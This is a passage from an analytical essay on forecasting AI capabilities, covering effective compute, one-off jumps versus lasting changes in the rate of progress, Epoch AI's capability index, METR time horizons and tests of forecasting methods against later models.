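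Only A is a frontier model under California's definition. The EU's threshold also covers B. C is below both thresholds, though it beats A at mathematics and on the index, so a regulator would have to find it by testing.

The count is more informative about what A could become. Giving A the same RL as B, over the same number of tokens, would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as B's took, because A is five times as large. This would raise A's total by a quarter. With its lower loss and greater knowledge, A would then probably overtake both others, and a regulator who had dismissed it because of its index score would have tested the wrong system.

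## What jumps do to forecasts based on compute

To estimate what future AI systems will be able to do, forecasters project how much physical compute developers will use, multiply it by the expected improvement in methods to get effective compute, and estimate what a system with that much effective compute could do. A jump can make the last two steps inaccurate. The size of the error depends on whether the jump happens once or speeds up all later progress.

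### From chips to capabilities

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is a well-known forecast based on compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains it using two figures. GPT-4 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, and Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting report, gave a median estimate of 10^35 FLOP for training a human-level AI. Training a system that could do 20% of jobs must take an amount between the two. Davidson also modelled how AI would speed up progress by taking over part of the research.

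Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. They assume that more compute and better methods each contributed half of recent progress, or a factor of about 3.2 each. At that tenfold rate, effective compute would take 11 years to grow from 10^24 to 10^35, ignoring any speed-up from AI doing research.

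Every step assumes a steady trend. The first assumes that spending and chip supply keep growing at the same rate. The second assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate and help equally at every scale, although the comparison between LSTMs and transformers shows that the benefit of some methods depends on scale. The third assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds as much capability as before. Davidson and Houlden list this third assumption among their model's limitations. The assumption could be too optimistic if developers have to spend much of their compute on producing data, or too pessimistic if they find designs that scale better.

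In the 11-year example, a surprise at the end of the first year would change the forecast like this:

| Surprise after one year | Total time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| None | 11 years |
| One method multiplies effective compute by 10 | 10 years |
| Growth rises permanently to 100-fold a year | 6 years |
| The target turns out to need only 10^32 FLOP | 8 years |

A single large gain changes a forecast's date much less than a lasting change in the rate of progress does. By the earlier rough estimate, matching o1 through pretraining alone would have taken 5 to 35 times GPT-4o's compute. At tenfold growth a year, a one-off gain of that size would bring a forecast forward by 8 to 19 months.

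### How sudden gains can add up to a steady trend

Developers improve models through many separate changes to data, design, training and tools. Suppose they find about 24 improvements a year at random times, and each suddenly adds half a point to a capability index. The index then rises by 12 points in an average year, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If they instead find about two improvements a year worth six points each, the average rise is the same, but the standard deviation is 8.5 and the index doesn't rise in about one year in seven.

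Progress in the first part of 2025 looked more like the first case. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) looked back on arguments that much more RL and larger training runs might produce very fast progress. That could have meant a model that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, by METR's measure of task length. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

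Averaging works less well if a few methods account for most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated. It also fails if one method makes many later ones possible. Large-scale RL may be such a method, since it made long reasoning more useful and gave developers a reason to build new practice problems and tools. The trend could then stay steeper long after the first jump.

### The break in the capability index

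Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

Progress sped up on two measures built in different ways, which is good evidence of a real change, but the size of the change is uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 110 in January 2022 to 127 in April 2024, or about 8 points a year. It then reached 154 by November 2025, a rise of about 17 points a year. But GPT-3.5 scored 119 within the first two months, which accounts for about half of the first 17 points. Measured from GPT-3.5, the earlier rate is about 4 points a year, so the acceleration would be fourfold rather than twofold. The older scores are also imprecise.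 The confidence interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, which is wider than the 17-point rise up to April 2024.

The date doesn't quite fit the usual explanation either. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. By then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had raised the record to 132. Better data or other changes in pretraining may have contributed. The estimated date may also be too early, because scores jumped soon afterwards, from 135 for o1-preview to 142 for o1 in December.

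Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better it is at the things people care about. A curve that bends on one scale can be straight on another that ranks the models in the same order, so benchmarks alone can't establish that progress is accelerating. This is a good reason not to treat "90% faster" as a fact about AI in general, though the acceleration still matters to someone forecasting the index itself.

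### METR's time horizons

METR's scale has units that are easier to interpret. Human experts do each task, and METR records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. In the version of the curve that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their baseline,

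log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the model's ability and β is the same for all models. The chance is 50% when t = 2^(α / β), so the time horizon doubles whenever α rises by β. Steady gains in ability therefore appear as exponential growth in task length.

The doubling time depends on which models and tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares its original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228:

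| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but changing only the tasks cut the post-2023 figure by a fifth. On the original tasks, the confidence interval for models since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196.

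*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old rate of seven months. But this doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove a slowdown, but it suggests that the trend became steeper around 2024 and has stayed roughly that steep since, rather than getting steeper every year.

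The doubling time also seems robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if every task really takes humans twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time could still change if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

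Part of the 2024 break may come from measuring AI ability by how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI follow a curve instead of a straight line. They found that tasks taking humans two minutes and tasks taking them 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed much of the easier range in 2024, so a modest gain in ability could have looked like a large acceleration. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February, had one of about an hour.

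This can't explain the fast growth since then. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which means it doubled in a little under four months on average. In this range, the time humans take on a task tracks its difficulty much better. Two models with wide confidence intervals don't establish a trend, but Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

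### Whether the faster pace will last

If RL brought a large but temporary boost, growth should slow once RL takes up a substantial share of training compute and developers can no longer scale it up so cheaply. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, forecasts this slowdown for 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows little sign of it so far.

Forecasts that extended the old trend were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the old trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the author raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, two and a half months after the previous record of about five. After that one jump, the author thought the 24-hour forecast was far too low. It turned out to be fairly close, since by November the best public models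 had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

The faster pace may also apply mainly to tasks that a program can check. RL works best on these tasks, which make up most of METR's tasks and many of the benchmarks in the index. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from the capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, which means that horizons on real work grew more slowly than the estimated ones.

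Anthropic's recent progress shows how hard it is to tell a jump from a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted the published scores quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope.

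Tom Davidson also doubts that AI's help explains all of the recent speed-up. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he attributes part of it to RL, which let the same research effort produce more progress.

One year of scores isn't enough to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and the two lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index that had been rising by 15 points a year rises by 25 in the latest year. If ten of those points were a one-off jump, the index should rise by 45 points over the next three years. If 25 points a year is the new rate, it should rise by 75.

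### Testing forecasts on later models

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well compute predicts the scores of later models. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted each forecasting method to older models and checked its predictions for the best of the newer ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the main factor behind a model's scores on many benchmarks or its Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

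The table gives the typical error in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main benchmark factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasts started from the release date and did not use compute. Release date has no direct effect on a model, but among the leading models it reflects both growing compute and better methods. In a simpler test, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models rather than just the best. Compute then did better than date, probably because developers also release many small models. The sample was small and some test periods covered only two months, so the exact ranking of the forecasting methods could easily change.

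They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% for models in a simple set-up and 87% for the best available set-ups. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they predicted 55% and 66%. The set-up made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with their simple tools and 62% in the best public system, with no change in training compute.

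Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them almost entirely to models that came before reasoning models. On SWE-bench, their forecast for the best set-ups seems to have been slightly too high. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at 75% in August 2025, when a straight line from 62% in early 2025 to the forecast of 87% in January 2026 would have passed through about 76%. In November, Anthropic announced 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which left the record about six points below the forecast with little over a month to go.

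That error is smaller than the method's typical error of 9.5 points, so the forecast stayed reasonably accurate even though developers changed how they trained models. But one benchmark is a weak test, especially when scores are close to 100% and can't rise much further. Forecasts that assumed much faster progress did worse. According to the same commenter, AI 2027, a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI, predicted 85% by the end of August.

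### Whether a new paradigm counts as effective compute

A far larger change than the arrival of reasoning models could break any of these trends. Davidson and Houlden consider how 30 years of progress could happen in one. AI could become 10^30 times as efficient, but they think a more likely route is a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress without much growth in effective compute.

A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that a large jump in capability without a large rise in effective compute is impossible by definition. Effective compute is measured against the old methods, so the jump must also be a large rise in effective compute, perhaps even an infinite one. Davidson replied that both descriptions can be right, because effective compute would have grown enormously when measured against the old paradigm but might have grown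 only a little within the new one.

Davidson gives the example of a paradigm in which doubling compute improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Ten years of progress at the recent pace corresponds to a 10^10-fold increase in compute under the old methods. In the new paradigm, a little over three doublings, or about a tenfold increase, would produce the same gain in capability.

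Which step of the forecast fails depends on the reference method. If forecasters keep the old methods as the reference, they can keep their estimate of what each level of effective compute can do, but the improvement in methods suddenly becomes far larger than a trend of sixfold or tenfold a year would have predicted. If they switch to the new methods, growth in effective compute looks steady again, but they have to estimate from scratch how much capability each doubling brings. The definition of effective compute keeps the accounting consistent, but forecasters can't use it to predict when a new paradigm will arrive.

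Mixing the two references can make a forecast wrong by decades. Suppose the new paradigm starts at today's level of capability, and physical compute grows 3.2-fold a year with no further improvement in methods. The old target of 10^35 FLOP was 10^11 times the starting point. Under the new methods, the same capability takes about 13 times the starting compute, which developers would reach in just over two years. A forecaster who measured growth by the new methods but kept the old target would expect it to take 22 years.
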